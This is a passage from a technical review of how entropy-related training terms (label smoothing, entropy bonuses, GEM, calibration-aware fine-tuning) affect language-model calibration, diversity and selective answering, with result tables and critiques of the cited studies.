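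The experiments on English data also varied the weight of the variance penalty. Between 0.01 and 0.05, larger weights lowered both perplexity and the variance of surprisals. Perplexity began to rise again at 0.07, where it was almost the same as without a penalty, although the variance was 15.8 instead of 17.8. More even surprisals therefore do not always mean better predictions. A negative weight of −0.01, which rewards variance, raised both perplexity and variance.

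To see how the penalties affected generation, Wei and colleagues sampled 10,000 texts from each English model. The penalties made the texts longer and more varied, and raised their estimated entropy. Dividing that entropy by the average length allows a comparison with the likelihood loss, which is the logarithm of test perplexity:

| Training | Entropy per text | Tokens per text | Entropy per token | Likelihood loss, nats |
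|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.6 | 22.9 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Variance of surprisals | 79.4 | 24.0 | 3.31 | 3.05 |
| Neighbouring differences | 73.9 | 23.3 | 3.17 | 3.05 |

Wei and colleagues do not state the unit of entropy, and the interpretation of this comparison depends on it. If the unit is nats, the unpenalised model was almost perfectly entropy calibrated, and the variance penalty moved it about a quarter of a nat per token away from calibration. If the unit is bits, the entropies are only 2.11 nats without a penalty and 2.29 nats with the variance penalty. Both models would then have too little entropy, and the penalty would have brought the model closer to entropy calibration.

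The unit seems more likely to be nats than bits. If it were bits, the unpenalised model's entropy would be almost one nat below its likelihood loss, whereas Braverman and colleagues found entropy above the loss in all four models they tested. But Wei and colleagues report their development losses in bits, so bits remain possible. The comparison between entropy and loss is also approximate, because the generated texts were shorter than the test sentences, which averaged about 29 tokens.

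### Conflicting results for label smoothing

Wei and colleagues used label smoothing to check whether any regulariser would have helped. It appeared to make perplexity much worse, and they took this as evidence that the variance penalty worked because it reflects a real property of language. Pereyra and colleagues, by contrast, found that label smoothing improved perplexity on the Penn Treebank.

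If training came near the minimum of the smoothed loss, that loss can't explain how much perplexity reportedly rose. Smoothing with a share of 0.1 should reduce the probability of a correct token by at most a tenth, which multiplies perplexity by no more than 1.11. But on held-out text from the English parliamentary debates, perplexity nearly tripled, from 23.22 to 68.26.

A possible explanation is that Wei and colleagues' software computed "perplexity" from the whole smoothed loss, including the part that measures distance from the uniform distribution. The last column below estimates what that would give for their vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, assuming that the unsmoothed model's probabilities were accurate:

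| Share α | Reported perplexity | Highest ordinary perplexity expected | e raised to the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.26 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| 0.05 | 40.79 | 24.4 | 42.1 |
| 0.1 | 68.26 | 25.8 | 71.0 |

The close match makes a reporting error plausible. On the smaller English dataset, the estimate for a share of 0.1 is 104, while the reported figure is 90.57. If the explanation is right, ordinary perplexity there was about 34 with label smoothing and 35.75 without it, so smoothing helped slightly, as it did on the Penn Treebank. Only the original code or a repeat of the experiment could confirm this. Until then, the comparison is weak evidence that the variance penalty is better than other regularisers.

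### GEM and the diversity of fine-tuned models

More recent work has used entropy regularisation to keep fine-tuned models from giving nearly the same answer every time. GEM, the method from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, changes how strongly training pushes down tokens that did not occur. It sets the size of each downward push using probabilities from a sharper copy of the model's distribution, usually at a temperature of 0.7, rather than the model's own probabilities.

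In the Australia example, the sharper copy gives "Canberra" 0.61, "Sydney" 0.23 and the other two cities 0.08 each. If "Canberra" comes next, the downward push on "Perth" is 0.08 under GEM and 0.125 under the likelihood loss. The upward push on "Canberra" also shrinks, from 0.50 to 0.39. Training with GEM therefore does less to remove unlikely alternatives that the model learned in pretraining, without pushing up the probability of nonsense tokens as a plain entropy bonus can.

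Ziniu Li and colleagues, who developed GEM, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 61,000 example conversations. The average entropy of its output distributions was 0.42 after training with the likelihood loss and 0.76 after GEM. The effect on quality depended on how many answers the model could give:

| Test | Likelihood loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Programming, at least one success in 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
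| Chat, win rate of one answer against GPT-4 | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat, win rate of the best of 32 answers | 47.3% | 50.4% |

A separate model chose the best chat answer. Single answers were about equally good with either loss, so the benefit came from having more varied answers to choose from. Variety is useful when a program can check or rank the answers, but this benefit does not show whether the model's confidence in any one answer is accurate.

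An earlier version of the paper, *Entropic Distribution Matching for Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2024), also reports lower perplexity with GEM than with the likelihood loss. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had made the model too sharp for new text. With unlimited data, the distribution that minimises GEM's loss would be flatter than the true distribution and have a higher perplexity.

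Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, independently tested GEM on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They used Self-BLEU to measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlapped (lower scores mean more variety). On short writing and instruction prompts, the scores were 36 to 47 after ordinary fine-tuning and 18 to 30 after GEM. But an automated judge rated GEM's answers slightly lower, by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

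They also prove that GEM has the same gradient as the likelihood loss applied to the sharpened distribution, so GEM trains the model at a temperature of 0.7 and then uses it at 1. If training reached the minimum, the result would match an ordinary fine-tuned model sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the two differ in practice because fine-tuning stops before reaching it.

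Comparing GEM with an ordinary fine-tuned model sampled at a suitably higher temperature would test how much GEM adds, but neither study does this in its main comparisons. Li and colleagues sampled every model's chat and programming answers at a temperature of 0.6. If the equivalence were exact, the model trained with the likelihood loss would have matched those GEM results when sampled at 0.86.

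The results on mathematics were less consistent. Li and colleagues found that GEM raised the share of GSM8K school mathematics problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 88.8% to 91.1%. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three specialised mathematics models and found that GEM lowered the corresponding share on GSM8K for all three, in one case from 81.7% to 76.2%, although average success per attempt rose slightly. On Minerva, a harder problem set, GEM raised the share solved at least once for all three models.

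Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with the weighting used in focal loss. It produced more varied writing than GEM in all six models. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in all nine combinations of mathematics model and test, but average success per attempt often fell. For one 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the share solved at least once rose from 81.7% with the likelihood loss to 88.0% with TOFU, while average success fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

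## Fine-tuning experiments that measured calibration

A few studies have fine-tuned models with an entropy-related term and measured calibration directly by comparing the models' confidence with their accuracy. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and perplexity, BLEU and variety are poor measures of this. *Uniform* regularisers, such as an entropy bonus or label smoothing, apply in the same way to every prediction. *Correctness-dependent* regularisers raise entropy on some predictions and lower it on others, based on the training answers. Most of the tests use multiple-choice questions, where confidence is usually an option's probability divided by the total probability of all the options.

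### Early results with text classifiers

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Rafael Müller, Simon Kornblith and Geoffrey Hinton found that label smoothing lowered ECE in image classifiers and a translation model. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kong, Jiang and colleagues compared label smoothing with a plain entropy bonus by fine-tuning BERT, an early Transformer, to sort texts into 8 to 134 topics. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest ECE on a separate set of texts, and they averaged the results of five training runs.

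| ECE | No regulariser | Label smoothing | Entropy bonus | Kong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| Web of Science | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Average of all six tests | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

The entropy bonus halved ECE on average and did not lower accuracy on any of the six tests. Label smoothing did about as well. Both methods had to spread probability over only a few possible labels, rather than over the tens of thousands of wrong tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

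Kong and colleagues argue that an ordinary entropy bonus also lowers justified confidence, so their method rewards entropy only on artificial inputs. They make each one by shifting a training text's internal representation in the direction that most increases the loss. For a second loss term, they shift a text slightly towards another training text and train the model on a mixed label, 90% one topic and 10% the other.

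On familiar topics, label mixing reduced calibration error more than the entropy term did. ECE on 20 Newsgroups fell from 0.116 to 0.080 with the entropy term alone, and to 0.044 with the best version of label mixing alone, the same as with both together. The entropy term was more useful for unfamiliar text. One test used the classifier's low confidence to pick out film reviews from newsgroup posts. The detection score, where higher is better, was 21.7 without a regulariser, 47.0 with an ordinary entropy bonus and 63.9 with the full method. When the artificial inputs were too similar to real ones, the classifier became underconfident and ECE rose sharply.

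### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

In their 2025 study, Huang and colleagues applied label smoothing to text generators, at every token of the example responses. They fine-tuned three models on three collections of instructions, with a smoothing share of either 0 or 0.1, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each cell gives the ECE without and then with smoothing:

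| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

ECE also fell on tests of sentence completion and school science. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. The instruction data also affected ECE. Without smoothing, Mistral's ECE was almost twice as high after fine-tuning on Alpaca as after fine-tuning on OpenHermes.

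To see how much of the damage smoothing repairs, one also needs the ECE of the base models. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, provide it for GlobalMMLU, a version of the exam in 42 languages:

| ECE | Base model | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
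| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Instruction tuning raised ECE in all six cases. Smoothing reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in Mistral and Llama, and left Gemma slightly better calibrated than its base model. Tuning also worsened calibration in languages absent from the instruction data. On questions in Yoruba, it raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing reduced the excess confidence.

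Smoothing helped less on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question in 29 languages, lowering ECE by only 0.006 to 0.022 for Mistral and Llama. These reductions are also hard to interpret because the figures for Llama's base model seem inconsistent. Its reported average entropy of 0.391 implies an average confidence of at least 0.68. Its accuracy was 0.192, so its ECE would have to be at least 0.48, but the paper reports 0.143. Either one of these figures is wrong, or the study calculated entropy or ECE in an unusual way.

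Smoothing presumably improves multiple-choice calibration by changing the path that training takes, for example by weakening the push towards ever larger logits. The minimum of the smoothed loss does not explain the improvement. At that minimum, each option's token has 0.9 times its true probability plus at most a few millionths. Dividing by the total for all options cancels the 0.9, so a model at the minimum would have almost the same multiple-choice confidence with or without smoothing. Whatever the cause, these experiments show that a term acting on single tokens can make confidence in answers better calibrated.

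### Why some small models gain less

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data and found that smoothing helped less as the models got smaller. They attribute this to the lower bound on entropy described earlier, which leaves smoothing little to correct in a small model with a large vocabulary.

The bound comes from how a model computes its logits. Each logit is the product of an internal vector of D numbers, where D is the hidden size, and a learned vector for the token. If no entry of the internal vector can exceed a fixed size, the vector's length grows at most with √D. The largest possible gap between one logit and all the others is then about ρ√D, where ρ depends on the sizes of the learned weights and the vector's entries. For illustration, ρ = 0.25 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens give these limits for the three Llama models:

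| Parameters | Hidden size | Largest logit gap | Highest possible token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 11.3 | 0.39 |
| 3 billion | 3,072 | 13.9 | 0.89 |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 16.0 | 0.99 |

One weakness of the argument is that the value of ρ is arbitrary here. Training can increase ρ, so a small hidden size does not by itself set a fixed limit on confidence. The limit also applies to the whole vocabulary, whereas the tests concern a few answer options. A logit gap of 11.3 caps a token's probability at 0.39 among 128,000 tokens, but allows a confidence above 0.9999 among four options. If the 2025 tests normalised over the options, as the 2026 tests did, the limit could hardly have prevented overconfidence.

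Gemma2-2B also complicates the hidden-size explanation. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models after tuning and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to *soft-capping*, a function in Gemma 2 that keeps logits within a fixed range. They say it lets small models become overconfident. But shrinking logits raises the lowest entropy a model can reach, as the same paper notes for temperatures above 1, so soft-capping should make overconfidence harder. Model size may have a real effect, but the experiments have not isolated hidden size as its cause.

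Label smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. The ordinary likelihood loss depends only on the observed token's logit and the softmax's normalising sum over the vocabulary, and efficient software uses this to save memory. Label smoothing requires the sum of all the logits as well. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma2-2B's vocabulary, a standard implementation used 28 gigabytes of memory to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues reduced this to 1.2 gigabytes by processing the logits in blocks. An entropy bonus would need a similar method, because entropy is also a sum over the whole vocabulary.

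### An entropy bonus after preference training

A plain entropy bonus has worked less well in language models than in Kong and colleagues' classifiers. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already been trained with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. They chose a fixed weight for the bonus by trying several values.

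For the multiple-choice test, the models were fine-tuned on Alpaca's general instructions and tested on exam questions. For the free-form test, they were fine-tuned on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, both sets of factual questions. To measure confidence in the free-form answers, the models were sampled repeatedly. A program grouped sampled answers with the same meaning and took each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer.

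| | Llama 3.1 Tulu | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice ECE, original model | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Multiple-choice ECE, entropy bonus | 0.143 | 0.048 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, original model | 66.8% | 44.7% | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, entropy bonus | 66.5% | 45.7% | 58.0% | 44.2% |
| Free-form ECE, original model | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
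| Free-form ECE, entropy bonus | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.111 |

On multiple choice, the bonus lowered ECE in three models, but Mistral lost 15.6 points of accuracy. On free-form answers it helped only Vicuna, which started with by far the highest error. This is roughly what theory predicts, since a term that flattens every distribution can help only where confidence is too high. But some of the changes may come from the training data, because the table compares the fine-tuned models with the original models, not with models given the same fine-tuning at β = 0.

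Label smoothing did much worse in the free-form test, with an ECE between 0.30 and 1.0. An ECE of 1.0 means that the model gave answers with the same meaning every time and was always wrong. This breakdown in generation is very different from the mild flattening in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so the result probably depends on training details.

Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, replaces the fixed weight with a two-level procedure. It learns a scale and a shift for each token's logit to raise entropy on separate questions, while still training the model's parameters to minimise the likelihood loss with those adjustments applied. CALM does not use the correct answers to the separate questions, so it too is a uniform method. It lowered multiple-choice ECE in all four models, for example from 0.335 to 0.082 in Mistral, although that model's accuracy fell to 51.6%. Average free-form ECE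 fell from 0.085 to 0.067, whereas the fixed bonus raised it to 0.102. Results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs, so the exact size of their improvement is uncertain.

### A loss that depends on whether the token is right

Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, replaced the likelihood loss with one that rewards low entropy on correct tokens and high entropy on wrong ones. They call it *uncertainty-aware causal language modelling*. The calculation has three steps:

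1. At each position, the program compares the model's most likely token with the token in the training text and marks the position right or wrong.
2. It passes the entropy H through the function tanh, which is 0 at zero entropy and approaches 1 as entropy grows. At 2 nats it is already 0.96.
3. If the most likely token has probability p, a right position contributes −(1 − p) × log(1 − tanh H) and a wrong one −p × log(tanh H). The program averages right and wrong positions separately and adds the two averages.

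In the example about Australia, "Canberra" is the model's most likely token. The table compares the original distribution with the sharper one in which "Canberra" has 0.97 and each other city 0.01:

| Probability of "Canberra" | Entropy | Loss if "Canberra" is right | Loss if another city is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.213 | 0.909 | 0.089 |
| 0.97 | 0.168 | 0.005 | 1.741 |

The loss penalises high confidence in wrong tokens and low confidence in correct ones. When the model's top token is wrong, the loss is the same whichever token was correct. It therefore discourages the wrong token but, unlike the likelihood loss, doesn't directly raise the probability of the correct one.

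Calibrated probabilities also do not generally minimise the loss. The loss averages right and wrong positions separately, so the weight of each position depends on how many others in the batch are right. In a batch that is 80% right overall, with two possible tokens at each position, top tokens that are right 95%, 80% and 60% of the time minimise the loss at probabilities of about 0.85, 0.67 and 0.50. In a batch that is 60% right overall, a top token that is right 60% of the time gets 0.67 instead. These figures are calculated from the formula, and no experiment has tested them. They suggest that the loss should be better at separating right answers from wrong ones than at matching confidence to accuracy.

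Krishnan and colleagues tested free-form answers on CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer, and TriviaQA, which requires the model to recall facts. They fine-tuned on 20% of the questions and tested on the rest. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3.

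| Model and questions | ECE, no fine-tuning | ECE, likelihood loss | ECE, new loss | Accuracy, likelihood loss | Accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.009 | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, CoQA | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.209 | 65.3% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.137 | 69.7% | 77.1% |

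ECE became very low on CoQA but stayed high on TriviaQA, where the models had to rely on memory. Another table in the paper gives different accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA (63.9% and 67.5%), so the gain over ordinary fine-tuning is either 5.8 or 3.7 points, depending on the table.

Discrimination between right and wrong answers improved mostly on CoQA. One of the confidence measures was *semantic entropy*, which is high when sampled answers differ in meaning. For Llama-2-7B on CoQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.689 with the likelihood loss to 0.774 with the new loss. On TriviaQA, it rose only from 0.837 to 0.842.

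Several tests used data outside the training set, but they measured discrimination rather than ECE. Using average token entropy, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on CoQA reached an AUROC of 0.827 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.720 after ordinary fine-tuning. Entropy also became better at identifying biomedical questions as unfamiliar, with AUROC rising from 0.783 to 0.903. That test is less convincing because the CoQA prompts contained a passage and the biomedical ones did not, so entropy could have separated them by format alone. For biographies, semantic entropy remained close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.535.

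The new loss worked less well when added to the likelihood loss. Krishnan and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the two, with a weight of 0.2 on the new loss early in training and 0.8 later. On CoQA with the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.632 with the likelihood loss, 0.740 with the new loss and 0.618 with the sum. The sum kept less than half of the new loss's gain in the AUROC of semantic entropy. Results for the new loss alone therefore do not reliably predict the effect of adding a similar term to ordinary training. The comparison methods did not include label smoothing or a plain entropy bonus, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required information about correctness.

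### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, used information about errors in groups of questions. They studied the four preference-trained models that Jin and colleagues later used. In their account, preference training teaches a model to favour one response of a pair more strongly than people do, and this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

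Xiao and colleagues divide models into two regimes by comparing their accuracy with that of a target model, the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. Less accurate models are in the *calibratable regime*, where they can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and more accurate models are in the *non-calibratable regime*, where perfect calibration is impossible by definition. They also prove that, for any accuracy, some model with that accuracy has a class-wise ECE (the average error across all the options) of at most twice the difference between its accuracy and the target's. If the target is 60% accurate, for instance, some model with 70% accuracy has a class-wise ECE of at most 0.2.

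The name of the second regime is misleading. A model can reach zero ECE on its chosen answers at any accuracy by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The proofs also assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Under that assumption, a model that gives every correct answer a probability of 1 is both perfectly calibrated and 100% accurate, so no model can exceed the target. The regimes make more sense as a description of practice, where training that greatly raises accuracy also tends to leave a model overconfident.

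For the calibratable regime, Xiao and colleagues use *calibration-aware fine-tuning* (CFT). Despite its name, the reported version has no calibration term. It is ordinary fine-tuning with the likelihood loss on the answer letters of 3,000 exam questions, because adding a calibration term made little difference. For the other regime, regularised CFT also trains on the wording of the questions and adds a penalty in three steps:

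1. Before each pass through the data, the program groups the training questions by the model's confidence and calculates the accuracy of each group.
2. It sets a target for each question. If the group with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 is 60% right, the target for the chosen option is 0.6, and the other options share the remaining 0.4 with their order unchanged.
3. The loss adds λ times the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the target.

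This penalty lowers confidence in overconfident groups and raises it in underconfident ones. Unlike Krishnan and colleagues' loss, it penalises miscalibration directly. But it treats right and wrong answers in the same group alike, and it measures accuracy on the training questions. As the model memorises their answers, accuracy in every group approaches 100%, and the penalty pushes confidence towards the same level.

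Each cell below gives the ECE on new questions from the same sources as the training data, followed by the ECE on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions from a different source:

| Model | Preference-trained | Label smoothing | CFT | Regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.190 / 0.101 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.122 / 0.082 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.047 / 0.067 |
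| OLMo 2 | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.101 / 0.050 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Mistral | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.187 / 0.112 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |

CFT had the lowest ECE of these methods in all eight comparisons, and accuracy also rose. Since the reported CFT has no calibration term, the improvement must come from fine-tuning on suitable questions. Label smoothing did worse than CFT every time, so if the other training settings were the same, smoothing the targets made calibration worse, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found.

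Regularised CFT raised accuracy on the familiar sources by 17 to 23 percentage points, but on ARC-Challenge it was no more accurate than CFT overall. Such a large gain from 3,000 questions is unusual. Close overlap between training and test questions could explain it, although the paper does not report any.

An experiment that varied λ gives the best indication of what the penalty contributes. Each cell shows ECE and then accuracy on the familiar sources:

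| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.088, 90% | 0.154, 84% | 0.090, 83% | 0.018, 44% |
| Vicuna | 0.122, 83% | 0.162, 73% | 0.047, 60% | 0.105, 39% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.100, 88% | 0.177, 84% | 0.099, 85% | 0.004, 49% |
| Mistral | 0.098, 91% | 0.132, 81% | 0.098, 83% | 0.037, 42% |

At the recommended weight of 1, the penalty improved calibration only in Vicuna, where accuracy fell by 23 points. A weight of 0.4 raised ECE in every model. With the penalty but no likelihood loss, ECE was close to zero, but accuracy was about 25%, the same as random guessing among four options.

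Jin and colleagues' study, which shares four authors with the original CFT study, did not reproduce CFT's success. When fine-tuned with CFT and tested on similar exam questions, all four models had an ECE of about 0.24, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 in the original study. The two studies used different batch sizes and training sets, among other settings. Because CFT's results are so sensitive to the details of training, the original figures are weak evidence for the method in general.

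### Whether information about errors helps

Correctness-dependent losses have a clear advantage in principle over an entropy bonus, which acts the same way whether the most probable token is right or wrong. But the likelihood loss used with the bonus already takes the right answer into account, moving probability from a wrong top token to the observed one. A correctness-dependent term is useful only if it adds to this effect, and judging by Krishnan and colleagues' weighted sum, it may add little.

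Jin and colleagues' study is the only one here that compares a plain entropy bonus with calibration-aware fine-tuning on the same models. After training on Alpaca, multiple-choice ECE was lower with the bonus in three of the four models:

| Multiple-choice ECE | Llama 3.1 Tulu | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0.143 | 0.048 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| CFT | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.204 |

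For free-form answers, they chose the best of three calibration weights for CFT in each model. CFT's average ECE was 0.111, worse than the 0.102 for the entropy bonus and the 0.085 for the models without further fine-tuning. The comparison gives no sign that information about errors helped, though CFT uses that information only through group averages, if at all. No similar comparison exists for Krishnan and colleagues' loss.

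The information is also less specific than it sounds when a loss scores single tokens. Suppose the training answer is "It is Canberra" and the model's most probable first token is "Canberra". The loss treats that token as wrong, although the model has the right answer, and raises entropy because of the wording. If the training text contains a false date that the model has memorised, the loss treats the date as right and rewards confidence in it.

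## Comparisons with correction after training

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 70 right. Its ECE is 0.25. Lowering every confidence to 0.70 reduces ECE to zero and improves the Brier score from 0.273 to 0.210, but does not help identify which 30 answers are wrong. If each question has two possible answers, temperature scaling with T = 3.5 makes this correction without retraining. A regulariser that only lowers average confidence therefore has no advantage over fitting a single temperature after training.

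Another model might also get 70 right, but give 60 answers a confidence of 0.95 (55 of them right) and 40 answers a confidence of 0.50 (15 right). Its ECE is 0.07, so it is less well calibrated than the corrected model. But it is much more useful, because a system can give only the 60 confident answers and pass the rest to a person, which cuts the error rate from 30% to 8%. This is *selective answering*, or selective classification when the answers are labels. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, here 60%, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Both depend on the order of the confidences, which AUROC measures. AUROC is 0.81 for this model and 0.50 for the one with uniform confidence.

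### What one temperature can change

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes a temperature fitted for calibration from the setting that users adjust by hand to make generated text more or less varied. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits a model's expected loss into parts, including one from miscalibration and one from the information lost when the model reduces a question to a confidence score. It shows that correction after training can reduce only the miscalibration.

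*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which fitted a temperature on 1,000 four-option questions, states that temperature scaling leaves the order of confidences and the AUROC unchanged. This is strictly true only with two options. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60 on one question, with the rest split equally among three other answers, and 0.55 on another question, with the remaining 0.45 on one other answer. At T = 2, the order reverses because the top confidences become 0.41 and 0.53. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), such reordering can improve AUROC slightly, but larger gains require a learned score that separates easy questions from hard ones.

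*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports a case close to the opening example. A Llama model's stated confidence needed a scaling temperature of 17.6, which squeezed every value into the range from 0.44 to 0.56. The reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.51 before scaling, so the stated confidence contained almost no information for any correction to preserve.

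A fair test of a regulariser would fit a temperature to models trained with and without it, then compare their likelihood loss and AUROC. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses the loss after temperature scaling to decide when to stop training. This gave a lower final loss on test data than the usual rule, which stops when the loss before scaling is lowest.

### Regularised networks after temperature scaling

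Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, compared the likelihood loss with label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the absolute size of the logits. They trained image classifiers on three datasets and a small convolutional network on the 20 Newsgroups texts. Each cell gives ECE before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five training runs:

| Dataset | Likelihood loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
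|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

Before scaling, every regulariser beat the likelihood loss on every dataset. After scaling, the likelihood loss was best on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and level with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and only the logit penalty beat it on 20 Newsgroups. Focal loss did worse in practice than the table suggests, because it lowered accuracy on 20 Newsgroups from 73% to 59%.

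Wang and colleagues attribute this to regularisation removing information about which examples are hard. Networks usually learn easy examples first. As training continues, the regulariser holds down confidence in those examples while confidence in the hard ones catches up. To check this, they recorded when the network learned each training image for good. With the likelihood loss, the largest logits varied widely and partly reflected how early the network had learned the image. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed them into a narrow range, where they depended little on when the network had learned the image. Stronger smoothing also left a higher ECE, even when they used the test data to choose the best temperature.

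This is only indirect evidence of lost information, since ECE does not measure discrimination. The likelihood loss is also not always the best starting point for temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues tried an *inverse focal loss*, −(1 + p)^γ log p, which gives more weight to examples that the network already predicts confidently. It made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than the likelihood loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On 20 Newsgroups, mild focal loss was best.

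### Label smoothing and selective answering

More direct evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024), which offers an explanation, based on label smoothing's gradient, for why the method makes it harder to detect a classifier's mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this effect for most methods for improving confidence, including popular calibration methods.

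Let qᵢ be the true probability of class i, V the number of classes and α the smoothing share. Subtracting the likelihood gradient on logit i from the label-smoothing gradient leaves

α(qᵢ − 1/V).

For the model's top choice, qᵢ is the probability that the choice is right. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down harder when the model is more likely to be right. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes makes two predictions with a confidence of 0.9, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other 40%. With α = 0.1, the extra downward push is 0.095 on the reliable prediction and 0.040 on the unreliable one. The reliable prediction loses more confidence, which is the opposite of what selective answering requires.

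A network that reached the minimum of the smoothed loss would still rank its predictions correctly by confidence, so the argument depends on the network fitting some inputs worse than others, as real networks do. Consistent with the argument, Xia and colleagues found that among predictions with similar confidence, networks trained with the smoothed loss had larger top logits on their mistakes than on their correct answers. Networks trained with the likelihood loss showed little difference.

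They trained two kinds of network from scratch on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and changed only the smoothing share. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy over all images. But when they allowed an error rate of only 1%, every smoothed network had to reject almost all images. A harder test added sketches of the same categories, which the networks had not seen in training. The table gives the error rate among the most confident 10% of predictions, calculated from the published counts:

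| Smoothing share | ResNet-50 | ViT-S-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
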